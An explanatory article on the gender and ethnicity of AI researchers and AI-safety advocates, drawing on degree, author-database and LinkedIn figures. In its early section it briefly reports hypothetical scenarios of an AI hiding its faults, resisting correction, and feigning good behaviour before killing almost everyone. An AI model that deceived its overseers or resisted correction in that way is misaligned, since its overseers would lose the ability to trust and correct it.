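# The demographics of AI researchers, and whether concern about AI safety depends on who its advocates are

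## What is being counted and what is being claimed

Most researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) are men. Critics say the same is true of the people who warn that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe, and they attribute the warning to the outlook of a narrow group, which they usually describe as white, male, wealthy and Western. People who share the worry reply that the group's makeup has no bearing on the risk, because a machine that could kill everyone would be equally dangerous whoever noticed it first. The dispute involves both a question about numbers (who studies AI, who does research on it, and who works on making it safe) and a question about reasons for belief.

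The debate over whether concern about AI safety depends on who its advocates are has run for several years in magazines and on social media. The *New Statesman* printed Kielos-Marçal's *Why men shouldn't control artificial intelligence* (2024) under a line that called existential anxiety about AI "just patriarchy's fear of itself". In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander accused the psychologist Steven Pinker of spreading the view that "we're only scared of AI because we're male". In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) rejected the charge, saying that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. Pinker noted in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) that Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three; Pinker thinks most such scenarios are preposterous. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker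 On AI*, Alexander (2026) addressed Pinker's arguments on their merits before turning to his conduct. Alexander wrote that AI models have become more intelligent with each generation, and that nobody has a compelling argument that the growth will stop just short of the human level.

### Researchers, worries and money

An AI researcher is someone who publishes, patents or builds new AI methods, unlike the far larger number of people who use AI at work. Some work on AI safety, which means preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, especially advanced systems that act against human intentions. Developers train a modern AI system on data and feedback instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, so it can end up pursuing something they did not intend. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but a system more capable than its makers might hide the fault and resist correction. Pinker quotes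 a scenario from the forecast *AI 2027* in which a superintelligent system behaves well until its makers believe they have solved the problem, brings cures and wealth to the world, and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

The risk of such an outcome is called an existential risk, a term that covers human extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some safety researchers think the danger is close. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes two of them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Buck Shlegeris puts the chance at perhaps 20% that misaligned AI will make normal life impossible within a year, through death, enslavement or collateral damage. A critical article in Fast Company Middle East points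 out that using "safety" for such risks is unusual, since in medicine the word refers to side effects and in car-making to crashes.

AI ethics deals with harms that AI already does, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Writers in this field often regard talk of extinction as a diversion. *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) points to data centres and military AI. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) responded to a public statement that had called for making the risk of extinction from AI a priority. It argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. The border between the two fields is not sharp. In *Who Owns the Machines?*, the software engineer Ian Duncan (2026) worries most about cheap AI-powered hacking of old power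 and water systems, which fits neither label well.

Much of the early money for AI safety, and many of its early people, came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. The cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried, since disgraced, was among the donors who championed AI safety. Longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority, links EA to this cause. An article in the New Statesman (2023), which calls the EA world "largely male", summarizes the argument that even an improbable AI catastrophe outweighs other concerns because all future generations would be lost. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a thousand would save, on average, eight million of the roughly eight billion people now alive, and far more if future generations are counted.

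People can worry about AI without accepting longtermism. If Hubinger's estimate is roughly right, people alive today are at risk, and concern for one's children is reason enough to worry. Criticism of longtermism therefore applies to only some of the reasons people give for working on AI safety.

### Four claims

Someone who says that only a certain kind of man worries about AI may be making any of four claims. The composition claim is that AI safety advocates come mostly from one social group. The correlation claim is that members of that group worry more about AI than other people do. The agenda claim is that the group's makeup influences which AI risks researchers study and funders pay for. The debunking claim, which goes furthest, is that these people worry about AI because of who they are, so their worry deserves less belief.

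Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. Suppose nine out of ten members of an avalanche-safety association are men from ski resorts, so the composition claim is true. The correlation claim would still be false if women and lowlanders fear avalanches just as much, and the men joined because their friends were already members. If men from ski resorts do fear avalanches more than anyone else, the association may still allocate its money according to accident records, as a board of lowland women would have done. In that case, its makeup has not shaped its agenda. If its makeup has shaped the agenda, the members might study the snow above the ski runs and neglect the snow above the village road. The villagers could then fairly object to the budget, but the debunking claim would still be false if the snow above the ski runs is as unstable as the association's measurements show.

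Head counts from degree records, author databases and surveys of the AI safety community bear on the composition claim. They cannot settle the correlation claim, because a list of members contains only people who joined. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field from Stanford University's HAI institute, puts women at 27.65% of AI authors and inventors in the United States. If the men and women in that population were equally worried and equally likely to act on it, about 72% of the safety advocates among them would still be men. Showing that men worry more requires comparing the opinions of men and women, both inside and outside the field. The choice of comparison population also matters, since a group that looks very male compared with the general public may look ordinary compared with the profession it recruits from.

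The useful evidence for the agenda claim is where grants went, whom organisations hired, and which problems people with other backgrounds choose when they have the money. Interviews and histories help because they can show how these choices were made. According to an essay in the magazine Undark, the claim matters because money and attention are finite, so a speculative risk can crowd out a present one. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes a related complaint, that AI safety work has traditionally excluded the public by design, which could be true whatever the movement's mix of men and women.

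The debunking claim needs the most support. It usually depends on the correlation claim, because maleness cannot explain a fear that women share to the same degree, although a critic could point instead to a narrower trait, such as membership of a particular subculture. Even a strong correlation would not show whether the group is seeing a real danger that others miss or imagining one. Settling that takes both an argument about what a belief's origin implies about its truth and direct evidence about AI systems.

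Duncan, a critic of the AI safety movement, distinguishes between two of its claims. When its members ask the public to trust them with keeping AI safe, he argues, looking into their record is as fair as an employer checking references. He considers their other claim, that AI will very likely kill everyone, on its merits and thinks it is wrong or wildly overconfident. On this view, even people who think poorly of the movement's members should still address that claim. He adds that the movement came to look prescient because the technology improved, while its members had become no more persuasive.

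### Limits of the counts

Even the composition claim depends on rough measurements. Sources define "AI researcher" differently. The Stanford figure rests on a dataset from the company Zeki, which finds people through visible outputs such as research, data deposits and new models. It lists 220,520 people in the United States. Only about 42% of them hold a doctorate, so a study restricted to people with PhDs would drop more than half of the group. Researchers at companies that publish little may be missing from such data. The dataset also leaves out China, which according to Stanford HAI leads the world in AI publications and received 74% of the AI patents granted in 2024. Any "global" share of women computed from it therefore excludes one of the two largest AI powers.

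A second difficulty is that most large databases of authors record names but not gender, so researchers guess gender from first names, a method called name-based gender inference. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, explain that the usual tools look up a name in a reference list, such as the US register of baby names, and find what share of people with that name are women. If 77% of people called Leslie are women, the tool typically labels every Leslie a woman and gets the other 23% wrong. A name's usual gender can also vary by country. Andrea is usually a woman in the United States and a man in Italy. Even a list from the right country can mislead in a male-dominated field, because a Leslie who works in AI is more likely to be a man than a Leslie picked from the whole population.

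Lockhart and colleagues surveyed authors in sociology, economics and communication journals and compared 19,924 respondents' descriptions of themselves with the tools' guesses. The most popular tool, genderize.io, was wrong for 4.6% of people overall, but it misread women 3.5 times as often as men. It was wrong for 43% of Chinese women and 13% of Chinese men, and for all 139 nonbinary scholars, since it has only two labels. *Any Old Tom, Dick or Harry* (2025) describes the underlying problem as confusing the name that carries a gender signal with the person who bears it.

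Gender is hard to infer from many Chinese names once they are written in the Latin alphabet. The masculine name 张伟 and the feminine name 张薇, for example, both appear in an English-language database as "Zhang Wei". Without tone marks, thousands of characters are reduced to 375 syllables, according to Complexity Science Hub's *This is Not My Gender*, and native speakers can only guess from the popularity of the characters that share a sound. Better software can't recover the lost information. Wang, Cervantez and colleagues (2026), in *The Legibility Gap*, confirmed the weakness for East Asian names in a check on 4.5 million scientists, and their experiments suggest that human readers have the same difficulty. They asked people in China, South Korea, Italy and Germany to pick scholars for a publicity campaign, and told some of them what share of their first picks were women. In the next pick,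 this feedback raised the choice of Western women from 7.8% to 21.4% but hardly changed the choice of Eastern women, even among the Chinese and Korean participants.

The effect on a total is less obvious than the error rates suggest, because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel. Take the rates that Lockhart and colleagues found for Chinese scholars, and let *p* be the true share of women among people who are either women or men. The tool would report

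0.57*p* + 0.13(1 − *p*).

A group with 30% women would appear to have about 26%, which is a tolerable error. But a group with 50% would appear to have 35%, and one with 20% would appear to have almost 22%. The tool therefore understates differences between groups, and a large gain by Chinese women would look small. These error rates come from data on social scientists, and Lockhart and colleagues warn that the tool needs to be checked on every new population, but it will understate differences wherever it often misclassifies both women and men.

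Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving people out. *The Effect of Gender Diversity on Scientific Team Impact* (2025), a study of scientific teams, excludes everyone with the most common Chinese and Korean surnames and describes this as widely accepted practice. This removes the bad guesses, but in AI it would also remove a large part of the field, and the resulting share of women would apply only to the researchers who remain.

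Race and ethnicity are even harder to count across borders. US census categories make sense inside the United States. As Lockhart and colleagues remark, "African American" cannot replace the categories people use in Africa, and a researcher from the majority in Beijing becomes part of an "Asian" minority on moving to California. Broad labels also hide differences within them. For example, genderize.io misidentifies the gender of Chinese and Vietnamese scholars far more often than that of Indian or Japanese scholars. When Lockhart and colleagues tested tools that guess race from names, accuracy ranged from 47% to 86%. The best tool was wrong less than 10% of the time for white and Asian scholars, but more than half the time for Black, Middle Eastern and North African, and Filipino scholars. Any claim that AI safety is "mostly white" should therefore specify a country and preferably be based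 on how people describe their own race.

Asking people directly solves the problem of names, but people choose whether to answer. Suppose a community has 700 men and 300 women, and 20% of the men and 30% of the women reply to a survey. The sample then has 140 men and 90 women, so the community seems to be 39% female when it is actually 30%. Statisticians call this a selection effect, meaning that the pattern comes from who answers rather than from what is being measured. Research on AI safety is particularly prone to it because no register lists everyone who works in the field, and surveys tend to reach people through the movement's own mailing lists and events. Questions about opinion are more vulnerable than questions about gender, because someone who is very worried about AI is more likely to finish a long questionnaire about it than someone who finds the subject silly.

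## Degree records: the students who train in AI

Degree records largely avoid the selection effect found in surveys, because universities count all their graduates, including those who wouldn't answer a survey. American colleges and universities report to the federal government the degrees they award, along with each graduate's subject, sex and, for US residents, race or ethnicity. But AI students are hard to identify in this data. Although a subject code for AI and robotics has existed since 2016, very few schools use it, according to Stanford HAI. Most record their AI students under general computer and information sciences, which makes them indistinguishable from students of databases or networks.

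Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gets around this by counting graduates in groups of related subjects taken from a White House report on AI talent. The "AI-software" group includes AI itself, computer programming, and computational and applied mathematics. In 2024, about 121,000 people earned a bachelor's degree in these subjects, 95,000 a master's and 6,000 a PhD. Women earned 27% of the bachelor's degrees, 36% of the master's and 31% of the PhDs, although they earned nearly 60% of all American degrees. In the "AI-hardware" group, which includes electrical and industrial engineering, women earned 21% of the bachelor's degrees, 27% of the master's and 24% of the PhDs.

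Nonresidents, meaning students on temporary visas, earned 11% of the AI-software bachelor's degrees, 67% of the master's degrees and 55% of the PhDs. American statistics do not break nonresidents down by race or ethnicity, so the racial and ethnic figures for master's degrees and PhDs cover only a minority of graduates. Among residents, Asian and multiracial students are overrepresented in AI software compared with their share of all graduates, and Asian students are most overrepresented at the master's level. Black, Hispanic, Native American and Pacific Islander students are underrepresented at every level. White students are somewhat underrepresented too, except among PhDs.

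The other main source is the Taulbee Survey, a questionnaire that the Computing Research Association sends to North American computing departments every autumn. Its coverage is narrower. The *Taulbee Survey 2025* reports that 141 of the 226 invited departments and schools took part, 133 of them American and eight Canadian. Nearly all the American ones belong to research universities. But the survey separates computer science from neighbouring fields and states how many graduates' details the departments did not know.

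The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* reports that women earned 23.6% of computer science doctorates in 2024–25 (414 of the 1,757 for which departments knew the graduate's gender). They earned 21.6% of doctorates in computer engineering and 45.5% in information, a smaller field with 148 graduates. Departments did not know the gender of another 152 computer science graduates. Women's share would be 21.7% if all 152 were men and 29.6% if all were women, well below half in either case.

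### Why the share of women varies

Women's share of doctorates is 31% in Stanford HAI's figures and about 24% in the Taulbee Survey. Stanford HAI's figure covers more universities and more subjects, and either difference might explain the gap. The Survey of Earned Doctorates is a federal census of everyone who completes a research doctorate in the United States, as the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities* explains. It also lists computer science separately, which makes it possible to tell which difference explains the gap.

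In that census, women earned 23.8% of the computer science doctorates of 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate and sex*. This is almost exactly the Taulbee figure, so the gap must come mostly from which subjects are counted and hardly at all from which universities are. The AI-software group also contains about 6,000 PhDs, but the census found only 2,595 doctorates in all of computer and information sciences, so much of the group must have trained in other subjects, such as applied mathematics, where women earned 35.7% of the doctorates.

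Women's share moves in the opposite direction when we count only the people who gave AI as their field. The census lists artificial intelligence, where women earned 51 of 295 doctorates (17.3%), separately from data mining and machine learning, where they earned 20.9%. Women earned 48.6% of doctorates across all fields.

The 17.3% figure is the most specific available, but it comes from a small and perhaps unusual group. Most people who write a thesis on AI receive a degree with another name. Inside Higher Ed reported that 28% of new computing doctorates in one edition of the Taulbee Survey specialised in AI or machine learning. At that rate, about 615 of the 2,198 computing doctorates in the 2025 survey would be in AI, even though many departments did not reply. People who call their field AI may differ from people who do similar work and call it computer science.

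Women's share of AI doctorates also varies from year to year. It was 16.2% in 2021, according to *The Wide Gender Gap in Doctoral Degree Awards in Specific Academic Disciplines* (2022) from WIA Report, a news site about women in academia. WIA Report's *The Large Gender Gap in Doctoral Awards in Specific Disciplines* puts it at 20.4% in 2023, and it fell to 17.3% in 2024. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate* lists 167 AI doctorates in 2021, 211 in 2023 and 295 in 2024. Applying the shares to those totals gives about 27, 43 and 51 women. The share fell in 2024 because the number of men grew faster than the number of women. If nine more of the 295 graduates had been women, it would have stayed at about 20.4%.

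These differences matter for the composition claim because they determine what share of women to expect in an ordinary AI organisation. A safety group that recruited at random would be about 24% women if it drew from new computer science doctorates and about 17% if it drew from people with a doctorate labelled AI. A group with one woman for every three men, or 25% women, would be slightly less male than either pool.

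Most of the imbalance exists before doctoral study begins. In the Taulbee data, women sent 23.8% of the applications to doctoral programmes in computing, received 26.4% of the offers and made up 25.2% of the new students, counting only people of known gender. There is no sign in these figures that admissions committees reject women more often than men, though small differences between the figures mean little because one person can apply to many departments and fewer departments reported applications than offers. Women's share of computer science doctorates was similar among nonresidents (23.8%) and residents (24.4%). Interviews and workplace studies are needed to explain why women leave the field or never apply.

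### How many are White

The "White" share of new computer science doctorates in 2025 is 16%, 21% or 58%, depending on which graduates the denominator includes. The Taulbee Survey counted 1,909 of these doctorates, of which 962 went to nonresidents and 537 to residents, all of known ethnicity. For the other 410, departments reported neither residency nor ethnicity. The table gives each group as a share of all graduates, of the 1,499 whose residency was reported, and of the 537 residents.

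| Group | Graduates | Share of all 1,909 | Share of 1,499 with known status | Share of 537 residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White residents | 311 | 16.3% | 20.7% | 57.9% |
| Asian residents | 166 | 8.7% | 11.1% | 30.9% |
| Hispanic residents | 26 | 1.4% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Black residents | 14 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 2.6% |
| Nonresidents | 962 | 50.4% | 64.2% | – |

Dividing by all 1,909 graduates is the least useful choice because it assumes that none of the 410 graduates listed as unknown are White. It also makes nonresidents look like half of the graduates, when half is the minimum and the share would be 72% if all 410 were nonresidents.

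Dividing by residents gives 57.9%, and this is the right figure for asking whether American schools and universities give each ethnic group a fair chance. It says nothing about the people a visitor would meet in a laboratory, most of whom came from abroad. For that purpose 20.7% is closer, but it is too low, since some nonresidents are White as well. Let *w* be the share of nonresidents who would call themselves White. The White share of all graduates with known status is then

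(311 + 962*w*) / 1,499.

If 10% of the nonresidents are White, White people make up 27% of the total. They would be a majority only if about 46% of the nonresidents were White.

The critics' usual description is "white and male". The survey counted 233 White men among the resident graduates, which is 43% of the residents but under 16% of all graduates with known status. White men are the largest group among residents, but nonresident men earned about three times as many doctorates (725).

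Doctorates labelled AI follow a similar pattern. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate, citizenship status, ethnicity* lists 295 recipients, of whom 190 held temporary visas and 97 were US citizens or permanent residents. Of those 97, 58 were White, 25 Asian, six Black and five Hispanic. Those 58 White recipients made up 60% of the citizens and permanent residents and 20% of all recipients.

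A White share of 60% is typical of American doctorates. Across all subjects, White people earned 63.2% of the doctorates that went to citizens and permanent residents, Asian people 11.0%, Hispanic people 10.2% and Black people 8.1%, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. citizen and permanent resident research doctorate recipients, by major field*. In AI, the Asian American share is 26%, more than twice their share of all doctorates, while the Hispanic share is about half its usual level. But with five or six people in a group, one research team graduating a year late could change these comparisons.

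### Change since the 1990s

Women's share of doctorates in computer and information sciences was 15.2% in 1994, 21.0% in 2004, 20.1% in 2014 and 26.7% in 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients, by trend broad field of doctorate and sex*. The number of women grew from 137 in 1994 to 797 in 2024. Part of the rise of more than six points since 2014 may come from a new classification of fields, which the census of doctorate recipients adopted in 2021. The center warns that figures from before and after the change may not be comparable. Yearly counts in the center's *Research doctorate recipients, by trend major field of doctorate and sex* put the share at 21.2% in 2020 and 24.8% in 2021. Under the new classification, the share rose about two points from 2021 to 2024.

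The departments that answer the Taulbee Survey change from year to year, so the Computing Research Association tracks trends in a fixed group of 63 departments and schools that reported their doctorates every year from 2020 to 2025. In this group, the number of women earning computer science doctorates rose slowly, while their share stayed essentially flat. Current enrollment gives no reason to expect a sudden change. Among all the departments that answered in 2025, women were 25.0% of enrolled computer science doctoral students and 24.0% of new ones.

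At lower levels the share of women has grown while the gap in numbers has widened. *The Glass Classroom*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used federal records and its own list of AI-related subjects, which includes cybersecurity and industrial engineering. In 2011 men earned five bachelor's degrees in these subjects for every one earned by a woman, and in 2021 they earned four. But the whole field grew so much that the gap between the number of men and women rose from 44,716 to 84,064 a year. The rounded ratios imply about 11,000 women in 2011 and 28,000 in 2021. These figures can be used to argue for either progress or failure, but the ratio is the relevant one for the composition claim because it determines how mixed the pool of recruits is.

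The ethnic makeup of resident graduates has changed more than their gender balance. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), using earlier Taulbee data, found that 41.1% of resident computer science doctorates in 2022 went to people who were not White, up considerably since 2011. The White share, 58.9%, was one point above the 2025 figure. The number of Black graduates, however, fell from 28 to 14 between the two surveys. Some of that drop may be because fewer departments answered (141 instead of 182), but the Black share of residents also fell, from 5.1% to 2.6%.

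### Other countries

For comparisons outside the United States, Stanford HAI uses figures from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They cover degrees in information and communication technologies, which include networks and multimedia as well as computer science. In 2023, women earned an average of 22% of bachelor's degrees, 29% of master's degrees and 29% of PhDs across the countries with data.

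Women earn similar shares of computing degrees in the large Western countries. They earned 18% of the bachelor's degrees in Britain and France, 21% in Germany and 24% in the United States. At PhD level they earned 26% in Britain and France, 21% in Germany and 27% in the United States. Some of the highest shares are in eastern Europe. Women earned 32% of the bachelor's degrees in both Bulgaria and Romania, and 44% of the PhDs in Bulgaria and 40% in Romania. Percentages for small countries are less reliable because they can be based on very few graduates. Latvia's 86% at PhD level is the highest figure in the data, but the country had only 12 computing PhDs in 2022.

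Women's share of degrees is much higher at master's level than at bachelor's level in both Britain (33% compared with 18%) and the United States (35% compared with 24%). Foreign students might explain this, because the OECD counts everyone who graduates in a country, whatever their nationality, and most master's students in AI software in the United States come from abroad. If women earned 27% of the AI-software master's degrees that went to US residents, the same as their share of bachelor's degrees, they would have to earn about 40% of those that went to nonresidents for their overall share to reach 36%. This is possible, but at doctoral level women are no more common among nonresidents than among residents, so the explanation would have to apply only to master's students.

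The OECD data leave out India and China, and Stanford HAI knows of no single dataset that counts computing graduates in a standard way across all countries. This is the largest gap in the international evidence. US degree records cover the Chinese and Indian students who go there, but those students are not a random sample of the people who study computing in China and India.

### What degree records leave out

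Most people with an AI-related degree never do AI research. The AI-software group has about twenty bachelor's graduates for every PhD, and Western Governors University, which is mainly online, is among the universities that award the most bachelor's degrees in it. According to CSET, men there earned nearly 11 AI-related bachelor's degrees for every one earned by a woman, compared with 1.6 at MIT. A national total combines these two populations, although an MIT graduate is probably much more likely to design new AI methods. Doctorates are a better guide to future researchers, but they miss the many AI researchers who don't have one and those whose doctorate is in a subject not counted as AI, such as physics.

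Degree counts also reflect enrolment from years earlier. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* compared departments that reported in both 2024 and 2025 and found that doctorates rose by 14.4% while the number of new doctoral students fell by 12.8%. The 2025 graduates had entered in the large classes of the early 2020s. The number of new master's students fell by 15%, and Stanford HAI expects fewer nonresident graduates in the coming years because the federal government has revoked student visas and discouraged foreign enrolment. If that happens, the resident share of new doctorates will rise, and the White share of all graduates may rise with it even if no more White students enrol. Tracking what graduates do next, including who stays in the country, requires migration records.

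The federal list of doctoral fields has no entry for AI safety, so these records don't distinguish future safety researchers from future designers of advertising software. The records can show whether the people who train in AI are male, White or American, but not whether they are wealthy, because they don't include family income.

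## Workforce and author databases: gender and ethnicity of AI researchers

Degree records don't follow people after graduation, and most of the recent figures on the gender of people working in AI come from three private databases. Zeki, a company that tracks scientific talent, looks for people who have produced new AI research. Revelio Labs collects hundreds of millions of online career profiles, which the European think tank interface has searched for AI workers. LinkedIn studies its own members. Men are the majority in all three databases, but the databases differ on how large that majority is and whether it is shrinking, because each covers different people.

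### Authors and inventors

According to Stanford HAI, Zeki excludes people who only apply existing AI technology. It has found 658,000 authors and inventors at companies and universities outside China. Of the three populations, this one most closely matches AI researchers.

Women are 28.0% of Zeki's authors and inventors in India, 27.7% in the United States, 27.4% in the United Kingdom, 25.1% in France and 21.8% in Germany. Among the 21 countries that Stanford HAI lists, Saudi Arabia has the highest share (32.3%) and Japan the lowest (17.5%). The average for all 21, weighted by each country's number of authors and inventors, is 26.5%. The United States has the largest weight in this average, at 42%.

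Including China could change the share of women by a few percentage points. According to the World Economic Forum's *Gender Parity in the Intelligent Age* (2025), a white paper written with LinkedIn, Chinese nationals make up over a quarter of the world's AI talent, and the great majority of them work in China's AI industry. Suppose China has a quarter of all AI researchers and the rest of the world resembles Zeki's 21 countries. The worldwide share of women would then be 23.6% if women are 15% of the researchers in China and 28.6% if they are 35%, so men would be a large majority in either case.

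Zeki guesses gender from first names and uses a person's likely country of residence to improve the guess. It makes no assignment when the probability that a name belongs to a woman is between 45% and 55%. The published shares of men and women add up to 100%, so they apparently leave out people with ambiguous names. Using country of residence could mislead when people have moved abroad. For example, Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy but a woman's name in the United States, so a man named Andrea who moved from Milan to Boston could be counted as a woman. The many American doctorates earned by people on temporary visas suggest that such moves are common among AI researchers.

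Mistakes with Chinese names mainly distort trends. If Zeki's errors resemble those that Lockhart and colleagues found, they partly cancel out in a total but make changes look smaller. The data could then be roughly right about the present balance in AI but miss much of any shift.

Stanford HAI found in the Zeki data that the ratio of men to women among authors and inventors stayed flat in almost every country from 2010 to 2025, while the number of people in the field grew.

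Zeki reconstructed past years' totals from career histories, so a person who worked in Toronto in 2014 counts towards Canada's total for 2014. When a profile gives no end date for the latest job, Zeki assumes that the person is still in the same place and sector. Someone who has left AI without updating their profile can therefore remain in the data, and if women leave more often than men, the data overstate women's share of active researchers.

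Women's share of a database that includes everyone already in the field also changes slowly as new people join. Suppose a database holds 100,000 people, 26% of them women, and 20,000 newcomers join in a year, 32% of them women. The overall share rises by only one point, to 27%. But after fifteen such years it would reach 30.5%, and a rise that large should be visible despite some errors in guessing gender. The flat line is therefore good evidence against a large, lasting increase in women's share of the people who produce AI research, though a small increase could have gone unnoticed.

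An earlier, much smaller version of the database, from 2024, gives similar figures. Zeki then had data on more than 133,000 people and ranked over 33,000 women, about a quarter of the total. According to Zeki, women were roughly 22% of the scientists and engineers in the AI laboratories of major American universities.

### The wider AI workforce

*AI's Missing Link* (Pal, Lazzaroni and Mendoza, interface, 2024) covers a much broader group. From Revelio's data on 659 million people, it includes anyone who had ever held a job with "machine learning", "artificial intelligence", "computer vision" or "AI" in its title, or who had at least one of eleven skills, such as deep learning or TensorFlow, a software library for building neural networks. Of the 1,587,621 people included, 22% were women.

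Most of these people are not AI researchers in the narrower sense. Pal and colleagues identified 63% of them by skills alone, and about half of the skill matches relied on skills that Revelio had predicted from the rest of the profile. A student who lists machine learning after an online course counts as much as the head of a research laboratory. When the team looked up a random sample of 100 people, they could not confirm AI work or skills for 16 of them, partly because some had changed or deleted their profiles.

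Coverage also varies widely by country. Revelio has profiles for 94% of the American labour force but only 25% of the German, 11% of the Indian, 4% of the Chinese and 3% of the Japanese. It applies weights to compensate, but these provide no information about how people without a profile differ from people with one. The 22% is best read as a figure for countries where professionals put their careers online.

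Some of the national figures look doubtful. Pal and colleagues report that women hold more than 40% of AI jobs in Latvia and Finland, and they suggest explanations such as the Soviet Union's encouragement of women in science and Finland's equality laws. Zeki puts Finland at 26.8%. Errors in inferring gender from first names may explain part of the difference. Pal and colleagues describe Revelio's gender data in one place as social security records and in another as national census registers. If Revelio used American records for these countries, it would have misclassified many men as women. Jānis, one of the most common men's names in Latvia, looks like the American woman's name Janis, and Kari is a man's name in Finland but a woman's in the United States.

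Milan has the highest share of women among the large European AI centres, at 30.7%. This figure could also be inflated, since Milan presumably has many men called Andrea who may have been counted as women. It may still be about right, because Zeki, which takes the country into account, finds 29.5% in Italy. The two databases also roughly agree on Germany (20.3% in Revelio's data and 21.8% in Zeki's) and Sweden (22.4% and 24.9%).

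Women are more common among authors and inventors than in the wider AI workforce, possibly because much AI research takes place in fields that employ many women. Healthcare and bioinformatics is one of the most common specialisms in the Zeki data, and a biologist who publishes a new model for reading tumour scans counts as an AI author. This could also help explain why women's share is higher in Zeki's American data than among people with a doctorate labelled AI (17%). The 27.7% figure may therefore not apply to the people who build large language models.

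### LinkedIn's skills and hiring figures

Women's share of LinkedIn members who list AI engineering skills rose from 23.5% in 2018 to 29.4% in 2025, according to the World Economic Forum (2025). The gap between men and women shrank in 74 of the 75 economies that LinkedIn examined. The World Economic Forum notes that women may be leaving AI skills off their profiles, so their real share could be higher.

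Women are 30.5% of AI engineering talent worldwide, according to Stanford HAI's AI Index, which uses LinkedIn data. LinkedIn counts members as AI engineering talent if they list at least two AI engineering skills or have ever held an AI job, including as a data scientist. It uses the gender members state, or else infers it from their pronouns and then their first names, and it excludes members whose gender it cannot infer. The figure may not be comparable with earlier ones, because LinkedIn periodically revises its list of skills and the set of countries is different.

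A separate LinkedIn study, published in August 2026, found that women made up 26% of hires into AI roles in the United States in 2025 and 50% of hires into other occupations. Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026) reports that, among AI roles, women were about half of those hired as data annotators, who label the examples AI systems learn from, but only 18% of those hired as a "member of technical staff". The median listed pay was $51,000 for data annotators and $223,000 for members of technical staff.

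"Member of technical staff" is a common title in AI laboratories for people who combine research and engineering, so the 18% is probably the best of these figures for the companies that build the most advanced models. It is still approximate, because other technology companies use the title too. LinkedIn also normally counts each move between employers as a hire, so a few men who change jobs often could lower women's share without changing who works in the field.

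Women are also scarcer at companies that specialise in AI, where they hold 27% of AI roles, compared with 31% at other companies, according to Carrier Management's report on the same study. LinkedIn treats a company as an AI company if at least a tenth of its jobs are AI jobs, according to The Persistent. People at AI companies have more influence over how the technology develops than AI specialists at, for example, a bank or a hospital.

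### Why LinkedIn shows a change and Zeki does not

Both trends can be correct. Anyone can add a skill to their LinkedIn profile, while Zeki's database includes only people who have made a visible contribution to research, data or models. Since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, many people outside research have learned to use AI tools and now list this on their profiles. LinkedIn's fastest-growing AI engineering skills include "AI productivity" and custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users customize for a particular purpose, often without writing code. LinkedIn could therefore count a marketing manager who lists both skills as AI engineering talent.

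If the number of LinkedIn members with AI engineering skills tripled between 2018 and 2025, only about 32% of the new members would have to be women for women's share to rise from 23.5% to 29.4%. That could happen without any change in the share of women among AI paper authors. The rise may also partly reflect women who already had the skills becoming more willing to list them.

Each figure therefore suits a different question.

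| Population | Women | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Authors and inventors in the US, 2025 | 27.7% | Who produces new AI research? |
| People with AI job titles or skills, worldwide, 2024 | 22% | Who works in AI, or could move into it? |
| LinkedIn members with AI engineering skills or jobs, worldwide | 30.5% | Who presents themselves as skilled in AI? |
| People hired into AI roles in the US, 2025 | 26% | Who is getting AI jobs now? |
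| People hired as a "member of technical staff" in the US, 2025 | 18% | Who is joining the technical teams of AI companies? |

The first and last rows are the most useful for the composition claim. A critic could call an American safety organisation with 23% women unusually male compared with the first row, or unusually mixed compared with the last, so it is important to know where its staff worked before.

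The rising share of women in LinkedIn's data has little bearing on that comparison, because few people who have just added an AI skill to their profile are candidates for a research job. If some of these newcomers go on to study or publish, women's share of authors should eventually rise too, but the Zeki data show no such rise by 2025.

### Senior posts

The agenda claim depends on who makes decisions, and women hold a smaller share of senior AI jobs than of junior ones. Pal and colleagues found that women were about 29% of AI workers at entry level and less than 15% of senior executives (their summary says less than 14%). Revelio estimates seniority from job title, career history and age. LinkedIn's study of about 15,000 companies in 27 countries similarly found that women hold 13% of executive positions in AI, compared with about 19% in other sectors. In the United States, women were 26%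 of people hired as directors of AI but 20% of those hired as heads of AI, according to CIO Dive, a news site for technology managers.

A low share of women at the top can have two explanations. Today's executives may have started their careers when the field was even more male, in which case the difference will shrink with time. Or women may leave or miss promotion more often than men. Zeki's flat line is evidence against the first explanation, because it shows no sign that the field was much more male in 2010. But it does not rule that explanation out, since many executives began before 2010 or came from business rather than research.

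Boards of directors are just as male. A study of 140 of the best-funded private AI companies in California found that women held 15% of board seats and that more than 40% of the boards had no women (reported in Fortune, 2025). The second figure adds little evidence of exclusion beyond the first, because if every board had five members and each seat had a 15% chance of going to a woman, 44% of the boards (0.85⁵) would have none.

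These executives and directors run AI companies, and most do not work on AI safety. Their gender shows who controls the technology, a concern of many writers on AI ethics, but it cannot show whether a mostly male group of safety funders has chosen the wrong problems.

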